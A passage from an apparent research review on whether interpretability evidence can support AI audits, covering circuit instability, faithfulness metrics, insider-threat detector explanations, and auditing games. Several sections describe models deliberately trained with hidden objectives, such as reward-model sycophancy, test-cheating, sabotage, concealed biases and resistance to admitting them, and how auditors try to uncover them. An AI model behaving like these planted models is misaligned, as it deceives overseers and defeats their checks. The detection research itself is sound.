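One analyst keeps h₁ and h₂, sets the other two neurons to zero, and gets the right decision in all four cases. The analyst reports that the model checks whether the first applicant signed without the second, or the second without the first. Another analyst keeps h₃ and h₄, also gets every case right, and reports that the model checks for at least one signature and then rules out two. The two circuits share no neurons and use different steps. Testing more applications can't show which analyst is right, because both circuits already get all four possible inputs right. Statisticians call a quantity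 non-identifiable when even unlimited data cannot determine its value.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied the same rule in a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had 536 valid interpretations on average, because an analyst also has to decide which activations of a neuron count as "on", and several choices can fit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159, and both algorithms had perfect matches. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

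These counts probably don't carry over to language models. Many explanations fit a rule with only four possible inputs, and fewer were valid when a network had to learn several rules at once, as language models do. The researchers reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative neuron circuits in real models were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

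Whether this matters depends on the explanation's use. Both accounts of the signature model predict its decisions perfectly, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues acknowledge that this may be enough for some purposes. It isn't enough for a developer who wants to remove the rule, because h₃ and h₄ still produce the flag without h₁ and h₂. The completeness test from the last section would detect this.

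### What a faithfulness score measures

Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which earlier researchers had assembled by hand and given a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed only the test. They ablated connections instead of whole components, took replacement values from one altered sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method.

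The faithfulness score even depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one sentence and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. For the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher scores, and on a few sentences the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

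Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Some of these choices change the question. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the next word is always a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit needs only the components that select which name to give. Zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model produce a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Some of the conflicting statements in Mahale's study may therefore be correct answers to different questions, although the flip rate was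 still 70.1% when all analysts used the same replacement.

Faithfulness scores aren't a safe way to choose between circuits either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another of equal size but perform worse on new prompts.

### Could the circuits be interchangeable?

Circuits can look different and still do the same thing, in which case the flip rate would exaggerate the problem. Makou and colleagues tested this on a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then some other words, then the start of the sequence again, and must continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rarer words for others.

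The circuits differed by word frequency, but connections found with only one group of words kept 81–97% of their benefit on the other groups. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers repeated an extraction, only 1–2% of the group-specific connections appeared every time. They concluded that the discovery method had picked different members from a set of equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

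Mahale responds by comparing which sentences each circuit gets right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences on average, but some agreement happens by chance. If two circuits are each right on a random 60% of sentences, they will agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, without having anything in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

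Interchangeable circuits would have a kappa close to 1. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit gets right gives almost no information about which ones another gets right.

This shows that the circuits in the study are not interchangeable, possibly because many of them perform poorly. The smallest were right only about 51% of the time, and there is no reason to expect circuits that barely do the task to fail on the same sentences. By contrast, Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Mahale's largest circuits were 95% accurate and kappa was still below 0.05, but with so few errors there is little to compare. It is still unknown whether two good circuits for this task use the same mechanism.

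The objection doesn't make the filed statements adequate for an auditor. If the circuits are equivalent, "early layers" and "late layers" describe only the circuit the analyst happened to find, and the filing should instead describe what all the circuits do.

### Would an agreed protocol help?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared standards. Its main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

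Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and corrections at any time, and where the community turns recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it rests on and give it a score, which people would still check. If an assumption later proved false, the score would drop and anyone following the claim would get a warning. Lan and colleagues expect critics to object that standards could stifle a young field, so they want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can make work seem more rigorous than it is. The platform doesn't exist yet, and they haven't tested whether researchers would use it.

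Under Mahale's more specific protocol, the developer lists every defensible analysis, with a citation for each option, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports the flip rate, the modal share and the number of failed analyses. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. The protocol's weakness is that the developer writes the list. In the example with ten analysts, adding fifteen trivial variants of the five majority analyses would raise the modal share from 50% to 80%, enough to pass the loosest standard, so a regulator would have to set the list or at least review it.

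Better methods can remove some of the instability. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rerun the discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the example prompts and keep only the parts selected almost every time. This gives a mathematical guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that these parts stay in the circuit if a limited number of examples change. On the Mary-and-John task, the resulting circuit kept full accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary method. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. In Mahale's study, using the same random sample of sentences for every analysis lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points, less than fixing any other choice.

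*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) instead addresses the analyst's settings, keeping only connections that survive every setting in a chosen range. The result still depends on that range, and the method covers only one setting, how much of the network to prune.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation between samples by scoring connections with conductance. They also found variation that no scoring method can remove. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups depending on the sentence pattern, and the groups had almost no connections in common. An analyst who reports one circuit for the whole task would be wrong even with perfect measurements, because the model uses at least two.

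Until there are agreed standards, an auditor can ask for simple stability checks. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest rerunning circuit discovery on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits is above 0.8. They stress that this threshold is tentative. The average overlap in their own tests was 0.56.

A strict protocol could bring the flip rate to zero by prescribing every setting, which would make filings easier to compare and harder to manipulate. But other answers could still be correct. If a protocol led every analyst of the signature model to h₁ and h₂, they would all miss h₃ and h₄. An analyst could more easily defend the narrower claim that h₁ and h₂ are enough to produce the flag when the other neurons are set to zero. A second analyst can check that claim in four runs, and it remains true even if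 someone else finds h₃ and h₄.

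## Explaining an insider-threat alert by internal features

An analyst who fixes the units and the intervention in advance still has to choose what to compare the result with. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) tested how much this choice matters in a setting close to a real risk review. Companies monitor staff for insider threats, people who misuse legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving the company. Some detectors are language models that score how unusual each worker's day is, and a security analyst reviews the highest-scoring days. An explanation of an alert identifies internal features that are more active on days of misuse than on other workers' days.

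Angdembay distinguishes three levels of support for an explanation like this:

- **Associated:** the features are more active on days of misuse than elsewhere.
- **Dependent:** changing the features changes the model's predictions.
- **Supported:** the dependence is specific to the behaviour in question, and it survives the comparison and assumptions behind the test.

None of the three would show that a worker meant any harm.

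### Simulated workers and their scores

Companies can rarely share logs of their own staff, so researchers mostly use the simulated CERT data. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the program that generates this data. It simulates 500 days of logons, emails, web visits and file use in a large organisation, then adds a few incidents written with the help of counter-intelligence experts. In one of them, an employee angry about layoffs uploads company documents to Dropbox. Angdembay mainly used release r4.2, in which 70 insiders have a total of 1,362 incident days.

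Each worker's day becomes a short text. It starts with profile fields, such as the date, the department and simulated personality scores, and continues with counts of the day's activity. Angdembay fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on texts from workers with no recorded misuse. The anomaly score is the model's average loss per token:

Score = average of −log p(token, given the earlier tokens)

This average includes the profile fields, which can hide the behaviour. Suppose that on an ordinary day, a worker's text has 30 profile tokens with an average loss of 2 and 20 behaviour tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The score is (60 + 10)/50 = 1.4. On a day of misuse, the profile tokens are the same, but there are 60 behaviour tokens with an average loss of 0.8. The behaviour is harder to predict, but the score falls to (60 + 48)/90 = 1.2 because the profile makes up less of the text.

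Angdembay recalculated the scores from the behaviour tokens alone, leaving the model and its predictions unchanged. The table gives the chance that a random incident day scores higher than a random normal day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Tokens in the score | All workers pooled | Within each insider |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

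The right-hand column compares each insider's incident days only with the same person's normal days, which is the comparison an analyst needs when reviewing one person's alerts. Leaving out the profile improved this within-person ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The pooled figure, which is usually reported, gives little information about this ranking because 99.5% of its pairs match one person's incident day with somebody else's normal day.

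But the model still uses the profile to predict the behaviour. When Angdembay replaced a worker's profile with somebody else's, the loss on the same behaviour rose by 0.15 per token, so a typical token became about 14% less likely. Before fine-tuning, the same swap hardly changed the model's loss. A worker's role can be legitimate context, since a system administrator has more reason than an accountant to log in at night. Still, an alert partly reflects who the worker is, even when the score counts only the worker's actions.

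### Picking the five features

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Angdembay subtracted the original model's activations at layer 26 from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 8,192 features, at most four of which are active on any token. The explanation is the five features whose average activation on incident days most exceeded their average in a reference group without insiders. Angdembay used half of the insiders to pick the features and the other half to test them.

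This ranking compares insiders with other people. If one insider were the only person in the company who worked nights, a feature for night work could rank highly even if it were just as active on that person's innocent days. Something like this may have happened with one of the five features, since a single person accounted for 83% of its activation among the selection insiders.

Angdembay explored the problem further in a newer release, r6.2, which has only five insiders and 73 incident days. The features from the original ranking were active on 14 of those days, all from two insiders. Comparing insiders with their own normal days, and weighting each insider equally, replaced many of the selected features. The new features were active on 39 incident days, across all five insiders. However, one insider accounted for most of the difference that led to their selection, and in two of the five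 they were less active on incident days than on normal ones. Five insiders are too few to settle which ranking is better, but the results show that the features named in an alert depend on the comparison group.

### Removing the features

Angdembay then set the five original features to zero in r4.2. On the incident days of the 35 test insiders, the loss on behaviour tokens rose by 0.0044 per token (95% interval 0.0018 to 0.0073). The model therefore depends on the features, but only slightly. A typical token became about 0.4% less likely, and swapping the profile had raised the loss about 35 times as much.

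The score is the loss, so without these features, these days would on average have looked slightly more suspicious. This makes it hard to present the features as the reason for an alert.

If the features were specific to misuse, removing them should raise the model's loss more on incident days than on normal days. Instead, the rise in loss, measured against a control that removed five other active features, was 0.0046 smaller on incident days than on matched normal days (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0094). The features are associated with incidents, and the model depends on them, but they fail this test of specificity.

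Angdembay also found no support for an earlier suggestion that copying in the features' values from an innocent worker's day "repaired" the model's predictions for an insider. The earlier analysis had used the best donor day for each incident. With corrected data and an average over all eligible donors, values from innocent workers gave worse predictions than values from other insiders' incident days, after subtracting the same difference for the control features. This held whether the donors came from the same team, role or department.

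### What to compare a removal with

Any edit to a model's activations can disturb the model, so researchers compare the removal with a control edit that should leave the explanation intact. Many controls are matched to the removal in size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that removes other features until it has removed about the same amount of activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature with five random ones of similar size and measures them at the same positions in the text.

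Angdembay's first controls had faults that only a separate check revealed. One control, which removed other active features, edited 7,394 tokens, but the five selected features were active on only 68 of them. Another, which used random directions of the right size, strengthened the selected features on 7,499 tokens.

A stricter control leaves the selected features unchanged but otherwise resembles the removal as closely as possible. There are two standard measures of similarity. The raw measure weights changes in all coordinates of the model's internal state equally, while the scaled measure counts each change relative to that coordinate's typical size.

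Suppose the internal state has only two coordinates, a = 3 and b = 1, and the strength of the feature is their sum, 4. Removing the feature sets both to 0. The control has to keep the sum at 4 and come as close to (0, 0) as it can. Suppose also that the loss rises by 5 for every unit that a falls and by 3 for every unit that b rises. The removal then raises the loss by 15 − 3 = 12. What the control does depends on the measure:

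| Weight of a relative to b | State after the control | Rise in loss from the control | Removal minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw) | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| 1/9 (scaled, if a is typically three times as large as b) | (3.6, 0.4) | −4.8 | 16.8 |
| 5/3 | (1.5, 2.5) | 12 | 0 |

The effect falls to zero if a counts 5/3 times as much as b, which is a much smaller change from the raw measure than the ninefold change that gives the scaled measure. Both of these standard measures give a positive effect, so an auditor who tried only them would call the result robust.

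Angdembay calls the size of this smallest fatal change the tipping radius. The distance between two measures is the logarithm of the largest factor by which they disagree about the relative weight of any two coordinates. In the example, the two standard measures are ln 9 = 2.20 apart and the effect vanishes at ln(5/3) = 0.51, or 23% of that gap. Real models have thousands of coordinates, so Angdembay estimates the radius from the rates at which the effect changes:

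r\* = 2|θ| / Σ|cᵢ|

θ is the effect (removal minus control), and cᵢ is the rate at which θ changes with the logarithm of the weight on coordinate i. In the example, θ is 4 and the two rates are −8 and 8, so r\* = 8/16 = 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.51.

### How fragile were the effects?

Angdembay ran this test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 of the runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the gap between the two standard measures, and moving the measure that far removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. For the main detector, the radius was only 2% of the gap. Moving the measure that far reversed the effect, while changing the relative weight of any two coordinates by at most a factor of 1.22.

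Ordinary robustness checks would usually miss this, because when an auditor changes thousands of weights at random, the resulting changes in the effect mostly cancel out. The measure that undermines the effect instead moves every weight in the direction that weakens it. Random changes of the same size typically altered the effect by a few per cent, and by 27.5% at most. Switching between the two standard measures often changed the size of the effect but never reversed it in the main runs.

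How much this should worry an auditor is debatable. Nobody is likely to choose the fatal measure by accident, since finding it requires knowing the results. The danger is greater when a developer who wants a particular answer picks the measure after seeing the results, so Angdembay proposes fixing the measure beforehand and reporting the tipping radius. The 18% figure also depends on how distance between measures is defined. The logarithmic distance depends only on the largest change in relative weight, so slight changes to thousands of weights count as a small move. By ordinary Euclidean distance between the logarithms of the weights, the fatal measure lay between 6.5% and 141% of the way to the other standard measure.

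Most of the evidence also comes from outside insider-threat detection. Only eight of the 34 runs used models fine-tuned as detectors, and the rest used general-purpose models given web pages, CERT texts or real security logs. Angdembay evaluated each run on both standard measures, which gave 68 results. In 52 of them, the effect vanished even after allowing for sampling error. The main detector was the only detector for which this happened, in a run that Angdembay labels exploratory. The other detectors' effects were mostly too small to measure reliably. One detector, based on Gemma, was the exception to the 18%, with radii of 74% and 93% of the gap.

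Many days have no suitable control. Across four training runs of a smaller Qwen detector, between 64 and 196 of 600 sampled days had one, and with a Llama detector only three did. A company therefore could not use this method to give every flagged worker a tested explanation.

### What a reviewer could write

A reviewer should first check whether the five features were active on the flagged day at all. On 123 of the 1,362 incident days, none of them was. If they were active, the reviewer could fairly write something like this:

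> The detector predicted this day's activity poorly. It uses the five named features only slightly when predicting workers' activity, and no more on days of misuse than on ordinary days. The developer chose the features by comparing insiders with other workers, and one feature mostly reflects a single person. The features do not explain why this day scored highly, and they are not evidence of what the worker did or intended.

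The file supporting this statement should record which tokens the score counts, the comparison group, the control and its similarity measure, the tipping radius, and the days for which no control could be built.

The statement applies to simulated workers. Glasser and Lindauer warn that their CERT data can be used to test whether a detector finds the kinds of incident they wrote into it, but not whether such patterns accompany real misconduct. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the data also lack chat threads, project tickets and other records common in modern workplaces. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018, and reports that real employees' innocent behaviour is far more varied than simulated behaviour. A detector tested on CERT may therefore raise more false alarms in practice than in testing.

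Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a security team. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used r4.2, where one worker in 14 is an insider, compared with one in 800 in r6.2. Few of the studies reported how many alerts an analyst would have to read. Angdembay's training and validation data from r6.2 contain about 1.39 million ordinary days. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 14,000 false alarms over the 500 simulated days, or 28 a day. The release has only 73 incident days. Google's team designed its detector around ten investigations a day. The improvement in ranking from 0.684 to 0.851 doesn't show how a detector would perform under such a limit.

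Angdembay did not study analysts, so it is unknown whether these explanations, or the warnings attached to them, would improve analysts' decisions. Explanations can make decisions worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) recruited 83 people online and showed them a model that predicts every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Participants who saw little or moderate detail followed the model 69.5% of the time. Those who also saw charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates, all accurate but irrelevant to how the model decides, followed it 82.6% of the time.

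Even without explanations, analysts differ widely in how many alerts they escalate. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three security analysts reviewed the same queue of alerts and escalated 17%, 24% and 62% of it. A trial of feature explanations would therefore need many analysts, some shown only the alerts and others shown the alerts with explanations. Some of the explanations should be accurate but irrelevant, to test whether analysts can distinguish them from relevant ones.

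## Finding planted behaviours with and without access to internals

Angdembay knew which days contained misuse before testing any features, and most of the other experiments described so far also started from a behaviour somebody had already noticed. An auditor often has to find the behaviour first. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and other people, or AI agents, try to discover it. The organisers know what was planted, so they can measure whether access to the model's internals helps. It has helped in some games, but mostly when the model was easy to audit or the auditors also had the training data. In a comparison across 56 models, well-chosen prompts helped more than access to internals.

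### One motive behind 47 habits

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its target as a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. The target's training text included invented documents about a paper, supposedly from Oxford, that lists 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them.

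An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only one of the model's habits. To win, the auditor has to find the objective behind all of them, which is to do whatever the model expects a reward model to score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted behaviour in an auditing game. Their success doesn't show that looking inside the model was enough. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools had worked in earlier experiments with this game by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise write that earlier success depended crucially on access to that data. An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data is in a much weaker position.

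Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it has learned the answer.

### Agents that can play again

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden motive in 13% of runs, and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

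If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, four runs would contain at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many agents therefore did about as well as four independent runs would have with a perfect judge of their findings. Either the agents tended to fail in the same way, or the step that combined their findings often missed the right one.

The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model. The researchers caution that they developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rates may be lower on other models.

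Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been mainly an indirect way of searching the training data.

### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a tool that had never seen the invented documents in its own training text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible, and the score is the share of variance recovered:

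1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A good score doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the text is true, and some texts mention phrases that the model never received. The researchers read the texts for recurring themes and check the conclusions by other methods.

Agents that could read these texts found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without the texts succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found texts that described this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents in any set-up.

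This is the best evidence from the game that internals can reveal a motive directly, but it has limits. The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some information about the invented documents. The researchers would do the same with a commercial model, so this is a fair advantage for a developer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The results can't be compared with the 13% from 2025 because the agent was different.

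The choice of layer also mattered. Texts from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. Texts from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them, so an auditor who read only that layer would have missed the motive.

Access to training data could make the internal evidence unnecessary. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the autoencoder didn't help them. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they searched mainly in the later stages, where they expected the problem to be, and the autoencoder did help them.

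### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Testing tools on a single model with one planted behaviour can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench from 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of planting it (documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it) with two levels of resistance to admitting it (moderate or strong).

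The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of the 13 set-ups, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

Three of the tools make the model produce text it would not normally produce in a chat. In text completion it continues a plain document, in user sampling it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling it must begin its answer with chosen words. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

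| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (uses internals) | 22.3% |

Five of the tools use internals. Sparse autoencoders list the most active features at layer 50. The logit lens converts the activations at that layer into next-word predictions, skipping the later layers. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, here from layer 40. The other two tools steer the model at layer 40, one towards honesty and one towards confessing.

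These tools raised the average success rate only on the easiest group, the moderately resistant models with behaviours planted through documents, where it rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On moderately resistant models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On the strongly resistant models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of the five tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

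Even the gain on the easiest group may be partly due to tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 in that group. One of the six, a model sceptical of AI regulation, is their showcase for sparse autoencoders. The agent identified this model's behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and regulation. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two scaffolded tools.

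The 58.0% average for text completion also needs care, because the success rate was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups with behaviours planted through documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the other two. Asking a model to continue a document works well when the behaviour was planted through documents, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know whether it was. On the hardest group, the strongly resistant models trained on conversations, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

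Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two clean ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, and two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

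### How an agent loses good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output would identify the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but still failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

A tool can reveal a planted behaviour much more often than it leads an agent to the correct answer. Suppose a tool reveals the behaviour in 80% of models. If the agent uses it in half of its runs and draws the right conclusion from half of the evidence it gets, the tool leads to a correct answer in only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. Using the tool also leaves the agent less time for ordinary questions, so its overall success rate may even fall.

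Agents often ignored useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never used it. Agents with this plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-planted behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

Other tools misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those. Steering lowered success by 11 points on the easiest group. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that uses no internals, also misled agents. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their questions followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They became better at finding a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at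 finding one that withholds information to protect animals (37, down from 60).

Agents also failed to interpret correct evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Its sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A human auditor could easily make the same mistake, because a feature's label gives a topic, while the auditor needs to know what the model does when that topic comes up. In the showcase on AI regulation, the features supplied the topic, and the agent discovered the bias by questioning the model about that topic.

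### Weak evidence or poor use?

One could read AuditBench as showing that internals are weak evidence. Most of the output from the internal tools didn't help, even though the researchers had already filtered it through several stages to make it easier to use. The models should also have been favourable targets. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a problem that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Internal tools could therefore do even worse on models whose problems weren't planted.

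The other reading is that auditors use internals badly. The techniques behind the three best tools were as useless as most internal ones until the researchers added a helper that wrote prompts for them. With the same techniques, success then rose from about 35% to between 52% and 58%. The internal tools had no comparable help: the autoencoders, the logit lens and the oracles all read activations from 50 general prompts. A model that treats Anthropic's researchers differently is unlikely to show this on a general prompt, and no internal tool helped the agent find that behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the moderately resistant models, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A fairer test would run the internal tools on prompts like those.

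In other games, methods that used internals did better or black-box methods failed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. In another game they cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

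Both readings are probably partly right. The effect of scaffolding shows that a low success rate can result from how an auditor uses a technique, so AuditBench doesn't prove that internals contain little information. But even a better auditor can't get the hidden motive from an autoencoder that has no feature for it, as in the Oxford game. At present, an auditor can reasonably use internals to find leads, and should then test each one by questioning the model.

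A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. Of 100 models, the auditor would find nothing in 71, and 21 of those (30%) would have a hidden behaviour. With a detection rate of 22%, the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest group, that share rises to 44%.

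### Where neurons come in

These results provide little evidence about neuron-level explanations, because none of AuditBench's internal tools works with single neurons. Sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors are directions across a whole layer. The logit lens, the oracles and the natural language autoencoder take the complete activation as input.

The neuron-level work described earlier did not test whether an auditor could find a planted behaviour. Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons behind Llama's harmful advice about leftover pills, but they started from a prompt already known to produce it. Cammarata's "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B estimated how many neurons have one main function, and the model had no planted behaviour to find. Good descriptions of neurons might help an auditor more than autoencoder features do, or they might produce an even longer list of topics.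 AuditBench's models and agent are public, so researchers can test this by giving the agent descriptions of the most active neurons and comparing its success rate with 35.5%.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the alternative as working directly on problems that matter for AI safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. An auditing game suits this approach well because it tests whether a tool helps the auditor find the planted behaviour. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests as one of the projects that influenced the change.

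Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms and has had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

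Lindsey's reasons for the change make internals more important to auditors. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a reviewer who reads only their text may miss more. Lindsey gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. AuditBench can't establish how much internals would help in those investigations, because its agents have to discover a general habit, while an incident investigator already knows what the model did and wants to know why.

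The two announcements also give an auditor reason to question any filing that relies on a complete explanation of a large model. Two leading research teams no longer make such an explanation their main goal, so a developer who claims to have one should be able to show what it predicts that simpler tests do not.

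## What audit rules ask for, and how audit reports use internal evidence

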